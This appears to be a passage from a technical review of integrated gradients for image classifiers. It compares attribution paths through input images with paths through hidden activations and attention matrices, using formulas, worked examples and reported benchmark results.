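# Interpolating the input image or the hidden activations in integrated gradients for image classifiers

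## What integrated gradients compute and where the path can run

Integrated gradients (IG) explains the output of a neural network. When an image classifier labels a photograph "fireboat", IG gives every pixel a number for its contribution to the fireboat score, and these numbers form an explanation map. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method at Google in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and derived it from a short list of axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). IG adds up the gradients of the score along a path of images that runs from an uninformative one, such as a black square, to the photograph. Later researchers moved the path inside the network, so that its points are scaled-down hidden activations instead of dimmed photographs, or combined both kinds of path. These different paths can give different maps for the same classifier and photograph.

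### The class score and its gradient

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret as the amount of evidence for or against that class. A softmax function then turns the logits into positive values that sum to one. Papers differ on whether they use the logit or the softmax value as the class score $F(x)$ of an image $x$.

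The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes a little. (Each pixel has three colour values, and a map combines their attributions into one.) In a linear model this rate is the pixel's coefficient, which is the same for every image. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so the gradient at the photograph describes only how the score responds to small changes in that photograph.

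Large gradients can pick out pixels that the prediction does not need. In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues took a picture that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a softmax score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network depended on them, the researchers set those parts of the image to zero and ran it again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966.

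The cause is saturation. Once the score has reached a plateau, a small change to any pixel hardly moves it, even if that pixel helped raise the score. To test how common this is, the same researchers scaled the brightness of thirty random photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures, from zero up to the original. The softmax score flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. Softmax compresses large values, so some flattening is expected, but the scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too.

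Besides saturation, another problem with using a single gradient is noise, which makes the resulting explanation noisy too. When Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

### Adding up gradients along a path

IG replaces the gradient at one image with an average over many. Let $x'$ be the baseline, the image that stands for missing information. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

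$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the network receives the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ the photograph, and in between a blend of the two. The integral is the average gradient with respect to pixel $i$ over all the blends, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from the baseline to the photograph.

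The attributions add up to something definite. When $\alpha$ grows by a small step, the chain rule gives the change in the score as a sum over pixels, each term being that pixel's gradient times its own small movement. IG collects those terms pixel by pixel. Added over all pixels and all steps, they must give the whole change in the score:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is completeness. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it takes $m$ evenly spaced blends and averages:

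$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise checking the total of the attributions against $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding steps if the two differ too much.

Their one-variable example shows what the integral recovers. The function is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so an explanation based on that gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ alone produced the output. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half. IG multiplies this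 by the distance, 2, and gives $x$ an attribution of 1, the full change in output. The finite sum gives only 0.8 with ten steps and 0.98 with a hundred (counting the slope at the kink as zero), and the completeness check catches this kind of shortfall.

Any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$ satisfies completeness, but different paths can divide the same total differently among the pixels. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, the straight path gives the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value throughout. If the variables are raised one at a time, the second one raised gets the whole change, so averaging over the two orders gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective, though they prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables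 alike.

The baseline matters as much as the path. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends one with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's own score, which is easier to interpret than a difference between two scores. The baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its "elephant" score is zero, but attributions measured from that picture would contain traces of it. A black image and an image of pure noise both qualify, although black may give cleaner edges in the map. With a black baseline, however, a pixel that is black in the photograph has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and receives zero attribution, no matter how much the classifier depends on its being dark.

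Integration does not remove saturation either, because it averages the gradients from the flat part of the path with the rest. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) splits the path at the point where the logit has made 90% of its total rise. On average this happened at $\alpha = 0.28$ in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19, all convolutional networks. By completeness, the attributions from the remaining part sum to 10% of the score change. Yet the Euclidean norm of their map was on average 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the map from the rising part, because positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum but both add to the norm. The maps from the rising part alone were less noisy than full IG and did better in a test that removes pixels in order of importance.

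Two later methods start from this finding. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates the calculation on the part of the path where the logit changes, and *IG2* (2024) replaces both the straight path and the usual baseline.

The choice between logit and softmax also affects how much the saturated part of the path contributes. Miglani and colleagues show that, leaving aside the terms for other classes, using the softmax value $S$ as the score multiplies the logit's gradient by $S(1 - S)$. That factor is 0.25 when $S$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $S$ is 0.99, so for a confident prediction, softmax removes much of the contribution that the saturated part would make with a logit. Two IG maps of the same photograph can differ just because they use different scores, so a comparison of paths has to use the same score for each.

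### Where else a path can start

The formula does not require $x$ to be an image, so the path can also run through the activations of a hidden layer. In a convolutional network, each layer passes small filters over the output of the previous layer, and each filter (or channel) produces a grid of responses called an activation map. The grids get coarser with depth. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) examines a ResNet101 whose grids have 14×14 cells in the penultimate layer and 7×7 in the last. For a 224×224 photograph, each cell of the 7×7 grid covers 32×32 pixels.

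A vision transformer works differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ of them: 196 for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches. Each patch becomes a vector, called a token. The network adds one more, the class token, whose final state feeds the classification head. In every layer, each token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights form the attention matrix

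$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $q$ and $k$ are learned projections of the tokens (queries and keys) and $d$ is their length. Row $i$ holds the weights with which token $i$ draws on every token, all positive and summing to one. With 197 tokens the matrix is 197×197, and each layer computes several in parallel, one per attention head. The class token's row contains one weight per patch, so it folds back into a 14×14 map of the image.

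This grid keeps the same resolution in every layer, but information moves between its cells. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, so a token deep in the network can hold information from far outside its own patch.

For either kind of network, write the early layers as a function $h$ and everything after them as $g$:

$$F(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad z = h(x).$$

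An input path blends images, and every blend passes through $h$ and then $g$. A hidden path runs $h$ just once, on the real photograph, and then scales the result. Its points are $z' + \alpha(z - z')$, with $z'$ a hidden baseline, and hidden element $j$ receives

$$(z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha .$$

Completeness still holds, but the attributions now sum to $F(x) - g(z')$ and belong to hidden elements, not pixels. To get an explanation map, one has to combine the channels and upsample the grid, which means resizing it to match the photograph.

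Choosing a baseline is harder inside the network. Barkan and colleagues use the minimum of each channel for activation maps and zero for attention matrices. These values less obviously represent missing information than a black image does, because people can look at the image. A transformer layer adds its input tokens back to the output of the attention step, so setting one attention matrix to zero removes only the exchange between tokens at that layer and leaves the patch information in place. Along this path, $g$ depends on the tokens as well as on $A$, and the tokens entering that layer keep their full values.

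### Path, readout layer and integrand

Hidden activations can also yield a map without any path. The reference method of this kind is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for convolutional networks. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer ($A$ stands for activations, not attention) and averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse map, 14×14 for VGG, which is upsampled to the size of the image.

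IG and Grad-CAM differ in where the path runs, in which layer's elements receive the scores (the readout layer), and in what quantity the method sums along the path (the integrand). For a method without a path, the last column gives the quantity at the actual image.

| Method | Where the path runs | Readout layer | Integrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | No path | Pixels | Plain gradient |
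| IG | Images, from baseline to photograph | Pixels | Plain gradient |
| Grad-CAM | No path | Last convolutional layer | Position-averaged gradient times activation |

Every setting changes between the second row and the third, so if Grad-CAM beats IG in some test, the result alone does not show whether the path, the layer or the multiplication by activations made the difference. But the settings can be varied separately. The framework of Barkan and colleagues makes each one a parameter, and IG is the special case that interpolates only the image, reads out at the pixels and sums the plain gradient. One can also interpolate the image and read out at the last hidden layer, in which case each dimmed photograph passes through $h$ and the cells of $z$ receive the scores.

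Completeness depends on the integrand. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by 1. If we integrate the gradient times the current value of $x$ instead of the plain gradient, and keep the factor of 2 in front, we get $2\int_0^{1/2} 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 0.5$. The values in a map computed this way are no longer shares of the score, though they may still rank locations usefully.

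### Faithfulness

An explanation map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability to accurately explain the function the model learned, and contrast it with interpretability, or how easily a person can understand the map. They expect the two to conflict. A complete description of the network, for example, would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. Samek and colleagues roughly measured readability by the size of the maps as compressed image files. For VGG-16, IG maps averaged about 5,800 bytes, compared with roughly 700 for maps made by covering one patch of the image at a time. Samek and colleagues describe the pixel-level detail of IG maps as overwhelming to a human.

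A classifier may use parts of the image outside the object, so judging a map by whether it falls on the object, as people tend to do, can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which IG also marks pixels on the leaf underneath. Scoring the map by how much of it falls on the butterfly would count those pixels as errors, though the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

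Selvaraju and colleagues give better evidence that a map can look wrong and still be accurate about the network. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, where a person might expect a stethoscope. In the image-search results behind the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training data, the retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, up from 82% for the original.

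## The case for interpolating the input image

Someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "fireboat" wants an explanation in terms of the photograph, and interpolating the input image provides one. Each pixel gets its own score, so there is no 7×7 grid of hidden-layer scores to enlarge to the size of the image. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, which anyone can check by running the network on both. Every point on the path is also an image, so every hidden state along the path is one the network produces from an image, which scaling a hidden layer does not guarantee.

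IG's defenders also point out that the map depends only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers are arranged.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred axioms to experiments because every test they could think of mixed up three possible causes of a bad result: a faulty attribution method, a misbehaving model, and artefacts from altering the image. Besides completeness, they want an attribution method to satisfy these conditions:

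- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one variable and the outputs differ too, that variable gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a variable on which the function does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: if a network computes $a f_1 + b f_2$, its attributions are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

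Economists had already studied this mathematics as a way of sharing the cost of a project among its users. From that literature comes a theorem, which Eric Friedman proved in 2004, that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness together with the last three conditions. The theorem does not favour any one path, so the case for the straight line rests on its equal treatment of interchangeable variables. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, object that this symmetry condition ignores where two pixels are, so it makes sense only for inputs without any geometry. (Sundararajan is an author of both papers.)

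IG is implementation invariant because of the chain rule. With a hidden layer $h$, $\partial F/\partial x = (\partial F/\partial h)(\partial h/\partial x)$, and the product is the same whatever $h$ is. Some older methods, such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass finite differences back from layer to layer instead of gradients. The chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so these methods can give different maps for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this undesirable because training can arrive at different weights for the same function, depending on the initial weights.

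A method that scores hidden elements cannot be invariant in this sense, because the function alone does not determine what the hidden elements are. For example, two networks can compute $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$ on a two-pixel image by copying the pixels into a two-cell hidden layer and adding the cells, with the second network copying them in reverse order. For the input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero, IG gives the pixels 1 and 3 in both networks. Interpolating the hidden activations gives the cells 1 and 3 in the first network and 3 and 1 in the second, so the two maps are mirror images after upsampling.

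A hidden path keeps a weaker invariance. It applies IG to $g$, the part of the network above the chosen layer, so the scores stay the same if $g$ is rewritten to compute the same function. Whether the stronger invariance of an input path is worth having depends on the question. Someone studying one particular trained network may need a map that changes with its internal workings.

The axioms also allow some strange results. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) uses a function of two variables whose slopes are 1 and 4 while both variables are below 1, and 4 and 1 once both are above it. The first variable thus matters four times as much as the second at both $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(4, 4)$. From a baseline of zero, IG gives the first variable 3 and the second 4.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 13 and 7 at $(4, 4)$. The ranking flips even though the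 slopes are the same at both inputs. (These values follow from the IG formula. The paper prints different ones, with the same flip.) This happens because the part of the path where both variables are below 1 makes up two thirds of the way to the first input but only a quarter of the way to the second.

Akhtar and Jalwana's remedy is to use a baseline in the same linear region as the input. They look for an image that has nearly the same logits as the input but differs from it by at least some minimum amount at every pixel. Completeness still holds, but it loses much of its appeal because the attributions now sum to a value close to zero.

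### Why the maps are grainy

The usual complaint about IG is that its maps scatter specks of positive and negative attribution all over the picture, many of them far from the object. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues trace much of this to the path. On the flat part of the path, where the model's score hardly changes, the pixels' contributions at each step nearly cancel in the sum, but each one can still be large. In one photograph they examined, the score hardly changed after $\alpha = 0.3$, yet the gradients stayed large all the way to $\alpha = 1$. Because the gradients at different steps are correlated, the leftover pattern accumulates over many steps instead of averaging out, as it would if it varied at random.

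Miglani and colleagues split the path where the logit has made 90% of its rise and measured how much the flat part dominates the IG map. In Inception-v3, the full map had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the map from the flat part and 0.63 to the map from the rising part. The two partial maps had a similarity of 0.26 to each other. When they moved the split to 99% of the rise, the flat part's map still had 1.57 times the norm of the rising part's map, though in VGG-19 the ratio fell to 0.76.

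To compare how well each part of the path ranks pixels, the researchers removed pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the top-ranked and the other with the bottom-ranked, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the rising part alone, 0.249 with full IG and 0.157 with the flat part alone. Across the three networks tested, dropping the flat part improved on full IG by 10 to 17%, so saturation explains some of the problem but probably not most of it.

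This repair also faces a different objection to image paths. In Inception-v3 the rise ends so early that the shortened path consists of faint blends that are mostly baseline, and hardly any training images look like that. A classifier's gradients on such images may tell us little about how it handles real ones. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same concern about a rival method that switches pixels on one at a time, speculating that it would cause artefacts because some of the partly switched-on images could be very different from anything in the training data. Akhtar and Jalwana add that nobody has a clear definition of an absent visual feature, which makes it hard to check that a half-bright dog counts as a half-present one. The repairs below all keep the path in image space, so the same objection applies to each.

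### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues let the model steer the path. Ideally, they would choose the path $\gamma$ from baseline to photograph that minimises

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha} \right| d\alpha ,$$

the total of all contributions with their signs removed. Since that would require knowing the score everywhere, they use a greedy rule. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient at the current image, picks the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values, and moves only those. A pixel's contribution is gradient times movement, so moving it while its gradient is small adds little noise. Pixels with large gradients wait, and by the time they move their gradients may have shrunk.

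Guided IG keeps completeness, sensitivity, dummy and implementation invariance because it uses only gradients of $F$. Its steps have to run one after another, since each depends on the previous one.

In the original tests, the maps agreed better with human annotations of the object, with the area under the curve rising from 0.655 to 0.712 for Inception on ImageNet. The gain was smaller, from 0.499 to 0.516, when the researchers revealed only the highlighted regions and recorded the softmax score. On retina scans for diabetic eye disease, agreement with the annotations dropped from 0.833 to 0.619.

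Guided IG probably makes the unnatural-image problem worse. Halfway along its path, some pixels have their final colours while their neighbours are still black. Kapishnikov and colleagues recognised the risk and added anchors, points where the path must return to the straight line, to keep it close to familiar images. With 20 anchors, the retina figure recovered to 0.863, above plain IG. But the anchors only return the path to dimmed photographs, and the original objection applies to those too.

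### Blur IG

Xu and colleagues start from a blurred image and gradually remove the blur. With $L(\alpha)$ for the photograph after a Gaussian blur of variance $\alpha$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{\partial L_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha ,$$

where in practice the integral starts from a blur strong enough to wipe out the content. No separate baseline image is needed. A pixel's movement depends on how it differs from its surroundings at the current scale, so a black pixel next to a bright one can get a score, which is impossible for IG with a black baseline. The integral also shows at what level of detail the score rises. For "steel arch bridge" most of the attribution came while the blur's standard deviation fell from 6 pixels to 3, and for "maltese dog" it came below 3, presumably because telling dog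 breeds apart takes fine detail.

Of all the repairs, blurring the image is the most careful response to the unnatural-image objection. Xu and colleagues borrow a condition called causality from the theory of image scales. It requires that more blur never sharpen a peak or dip in brightness, so blurring only removes information. Under some regularity conditions, Gaussian blur is the only smoothing filter that meets this requirement. Blending the photograph with a noise image can create peaks that the photograph never had, and they blame this for spurious marks in some IG maps.

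The guarantee covers only the pixels, however, and the classifier can still detect something new in a blurred image. Xu and colleagues tested for this by recording the last wrong label on the path before the right one appeared, using 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 classes. For lemons, this label was most often "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with IG. They then measured the distance between the wrong and right labels in WordNet, a tree of word meanings. The distance averaged 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG from a noise baseline, and the test for a difference of more than 0.25 only just reached significance ($t = 1.674$ against a threshold of 1.660). At most, the experiment suggests that blurred images are somewhat more natural than noisy ones.

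### Spectral IG and two conflicting comparisons

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, also go from coarse to fine, but without blurring. They apply singular value decomposition to the difference between photograph and baseline, which splits each colour channel into simple patterns:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

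The path fades in the patterns with the largest $\sigma_i$ first. With the recommended setting, the pattern with the largest $\sigma_i$ fades in over the first 40% of the path and the one with the smallest over the last 40%. This order is meant to put large structures in place before fine texture can cause erratic gradients. Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG.

To compare methods, Kim and colleagues inserted pixels from the highest-ranked down, deleted them in the same order, and subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score. Higher is better. On ImageNet they found:

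| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG did not always perform best, and with ResNet18, Blur IG outperformed it on both pet and flower photographs. Blur IG starts from a different baseline than the other methods in the table, so its margin over IG is not due to the path alone.

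In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) got a much worse result for Guided IG. They tested it on three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, and on all six it did worse than plain IG in two of their three tests. In the pixel-removal test on ResNet101, for example, the area under the confidence curve was 0.577 for Guided IG and 0.388 for IG, where lower is better. Blur IG beat IG on all three tests for EfficientNet and MobileNetV4 and lost on all three for ResNet101 and the transformer DeiT3. The two teams used different networks and different tests, and it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. A repair tuned on convolutional networks may therefore not carry over to transformers.

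The first images on the Spectral IG path look like plaid bands of light and dark rather than natural images, because each pattern is a column profile multiplied by a row profile. Kim and colleagues prove that the sum of the first $k$ patterns is the closest match to the full difference between the baseline and the input that any $k$ such patterns can give. They say this justifies how they build the path but does not make the attributions faithful.

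### Changing the baseline or the weights

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines missing information by the output instead of the input, using as its reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method finds the shortest path from the actual prediction to the uniform one, using a standard geometry for probability distributions. It then adjusts the photograph in small steps so that the model's predictions follow that path, and computes attributions from the gradients along the resulting series of images. On six ImageNet architectures, the clearest gain was in Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a test that compares the size of the attributions with the size of the model's response, while FRInGe was only competitive on the removal tests.

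This path has the advantage of beginning at a real photograph, but nothing ensures that it ends at an image without content. A picture can confuse the classifier completely and still show a dog. Sundararajan and colleagues had used their altered microscope example to warn about such baselines, and Martino and Tschiatschek add smoothness penalties to limit high-frequency changes. Cui and Fan (2026) take the opposite position in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that an input matching a chosen output is almost impossible to find, so the baseline should be a black image. The network's output for that image should then count as zero.

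Myana and colleagues leave the straight path and the black baseline alone and change how each step's score change is shared out. Pixel $i$ gets the fraction

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\tau$ controls how evenly the shares spread. On flat stretches there is little change to share, so large gradients there do less damage. Their maps were on average about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method. In the pixel-ranking tests, though, the lead over the strongest competitor averaged just 0.44%. Some of the stability may come cheaply, since a larger $\tau$ pushes every map towards uniform grey, and a uniform map is perfectly stable.

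The method also violates the dummy axiom, because a pixel that the classifier ignores has a gradient of zero but still a positive weight, so it generally gets a share of the score. The images on the path are the same as in plain IG, so the objection that they are unnatural applies equally here.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over baselines sampled at random along the straight line. They prove that this is equivalent to weighting the gradients, and that with uniform sampling the weight at each point is $\alpha$. This weighting cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third, which reduces its standard deviation to about 58%. But it also halves the contribution of a constant gradient, so the noise shrinks less than the signal. The largest weights fall near the photograph, where Miglani and colleagues found the most noise.

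### Paths through realistic images

The direct answer to the objection is to keep the path among realistic images. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative model, a network trained to produce images like those in the data, and follows the shortest path through the images it can produce. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* combines this idea with Guided IG, on the grounds that Guided IG's intermediate images drift away from the data. Both methods make the explanation depend on a second network, so a strange attribution map could now be caused by the generator.

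In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, Manifold IG, which follows a more realistic path, scored within 0.006 of plain IG on all three networks. If unnatural images were the main reason for poor maps, the realistic path should have helped much more. The test is not clean, because the generator may have been too weak for ImageNet and deleting pixels also creates unnatural images. Still, Spectral IG, whose early images look like plaid, scored more than twice as high as Manifold IG on ResNet18.

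## The case for interpolating hidden activations or attention matrices

All the repairs to the image path still backpropagate the gradient through every layer to the pixels. With $F(x) = g(h(x))$ and $z = h(x)$ as before, that gradient is the product $(\partial g/\partial z)(\partial h/\partial x)$. If we interpolate $z$ instead and assign the scores to its elements, we need only $\partial g/\partial z$, which removes any noise the early layers add through $\partial h/\partial x$.

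The other argument for a hidden path is that it varies the evidence the classifier uses. Cui and Fan describe a network as extracting features in steps, with the most meaningful ones closest to the output. Dimming a photograph weakens the responses of the early filters and may change the late features erratically, whereas scaling down a late layer reduces all of its features by the same proportion. This also partly answers Akhtar and Jalwana's objection that nobody has defined an absent visual feature. In a late layer, a feature could count as absent when its channel has a low activation, though that assumes each channel stands for a feature.

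Cui and Fan have some evidence that the score is a simpler function of late features than of early ones. Using VGG and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they multiplied each activation by its gradient at the real image, which amounts to IG with a single step, and compared the total with the score change it should equal. The gap was 9.28 for features from the first of VGG's five stages and 0.87 for features from the fifth. With 256 steps, the gap was below 0.2 at every stage, and the calculation took 7.7 minutes at the first stage and 0.9 at the fifth. But if the score is nearly linear in the late features, a single gradient already describes it well, and integrating along a path adds little.

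### Layer-wise IG and self-attention attribution

The simplest way to interpolate hidden activations is to apply the IG formula to a layer instead of the image. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, implements this as Layer Integrated Gradients, which scores either the inputs or the outputs of a chosen layer. Captum's Internal Influence method also scores a hidden layer, but it integrates the layer's gradients while interpolating the image from a baseline to the photograph.

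Running layer-wise IG on several layers produces a separate explanation of the prediction for each layer. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, points out that each layer has its own baseline, so the layers' totals do not add up to the change in the prediction. IG-Lens, a method for language models, joins the hidden states of successive layers into one path and credits each segment to the layer where it ends. The contributions sum exactly to the change in probability because the method feeds every hidden state straight into the network's output head, but this leaves out any effect a layer has through the attention blocks above it.

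Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, moved the path to the attention matrices of BERT, a transformer that reads text. They scaled all the attention matrices of one layer together, from zero to their actual values, and gave the entries of head $h$ the scores

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \circ \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\circ$ is elementwise multiplication. Each entry describes a connection between two tokens, so the method scores interactions between words, whereas ordinary IG scores single words. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps.

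They found that a large attention weight often contributes little to the prediction. In one pair of sentences that BERT classified as contradictory, the marker separating the sentences had large attention weights but low attributions. The connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest attributions.

The researchers also tested the scores by removing attention heads. When they kept only the top-ranked 10% of heads on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy was about 60% with heads ranked by attribution and about 40% with heads ranked by the attention weights times a single gradient. This favours integrating, but the attribution ranking also used the gradient of the probability and took each head's highest score, while the other ranking used the gradient of the training loss and summed over the matrix.

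In *Beyond Intuition*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) use a hidden path for only part of an explanation. They apply IG to the last attention map to reduce noise, and use separate approximations for how tokens combine in the earlier layers.

### Deep Integrated Explanations in convolutional networks

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, developed a version for image classifiers, DIX for short, that works on both convolutional networks and transformers. It starts with the score difference that layer-wise IG explains. Let $g_l$ be the part of the network above layer $l$, and let $r(t)$ be a curve from the hidden baseline $z'$ at $t = 0$ to the actual activations $z$ at $t = 1$. Then

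$$F(x) - g_l(z') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\,g_l(r(t))\,dt = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_l(r(t))}{\partial r_i}\,\frac{dr_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

This is the completeness argument for IG applied to layer $l$. Each term of the sum is the score of one element $i$. Barkan and colleagues choose the straight path, so $dr_i/dt = z_i - z'_i$.

DIX then departs from layer-wise IG by multiplying the gradient by the interpolated activation:

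$$m_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 r_i(t)\,\frac{\partial g_l(r(t))}{\partial r_i}\,dt .$$

Barkan and colleagues made this change because it gave better maps in their experiments. They reason that an activation shows where a filter has detected its pattern and the gradient shows how much the class depends on it, so a good map should highlight places where both are large. With the extra factor, the method no longer satisfies completeness.

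The factor also exaggerates differences between cells. Suppose two cells of a channel have activations 1 and 3, the baseline is 0 and the gradient is 1 all along the path. Layer-wise IG gives them scores of 1 and 3. DIX gives them $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 0.5$ and $3\int_0^1 3t\,dt = 4.5$, so the second cell scores nine times as much as the first instead of three times. The factor also gives more weight to gradients near the actual activations, as Kamalov and colleagues' sampling scheme does for images. If the score saturates along the hidden path, it is flat there.

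DIX sets every cell of a channel's baseline to the lowest value in that channel's activation map. After a ReLU, this value is often zero. If a channel is active everywhere, its minimum is above zero, and only the cells above that minimum get a score. A channel with the same activation in every cell therefore contributes nothing to the map, even if the class score depends heavily on it. This could happen with a texture that fills the whole photograph.

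With this baseline, $z_i - z'_i$ is never negative, but the activation can be. This can happen in ConvNext, one of the three convolutional networks in the DIX experiments, because its blocks do not end with a ReLU. Suppose a channel's minimum is $-2$, a cell in that channel has activation $-1$, and the gradient is $-1$ along the whole path. Moving the cell from $-2$ to $-1$ lowers the class score, and layer-wise IG gives the cell an attribution of $-1$. DIX multiplies the gradient by the activation, which averages $-1.5$ along the path, and gives the cell $+1.5$, so it counts evidence against the class as evidence for it.

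In practice DIX replaces the integral with a sum over $N = 10$ evenly spaced steps, averages the scores over channels and resizes the resulting grid to the size of the photograph. It does this separately for each chosen layer and averages the maps:

$$m^S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S} m^l .$$

DIX1 uses only the last layer, DIX2 the last two and DIX3 the last three, so DIX3 needs 30 gradient calculations. The method combines layers because they hold different kinds of information at different resolutions. In *Deep Integrated Explanations*, the master's thesis on the method, Elisha (2023) credits this combination with making the maps faithful and accurate. The formula as written does not rescale the maps before averaging them, so a layer whose map has larger values has more influence on the average.

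In some networks, the path may matter only in the earlier layers. ResNet101 averages its last activation grid over all positions and passes the result to a linear layer, so the gradient of the logit is the same at every point on a path through that grid. With a baseline of zero, ten steps give the same map as one, apart from a constant factor. The path can matter more if the score is a softmax value or the layer is earlier in the network.

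### Gradient rollout in transformers

In a transformer, one could also scale the tokens, but it is unclear how to handle the class token. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026) points out that deep in the network this token already contains information from the patches. Part of the credit goes to the class token and is hard to pass back to the patches. After the last attention block, the class token receives all of the credit. DIX avoids this by scaling the attention matrices, whose entries still refer to particular patches, but it must then combine the matrices from many blocks into one map.

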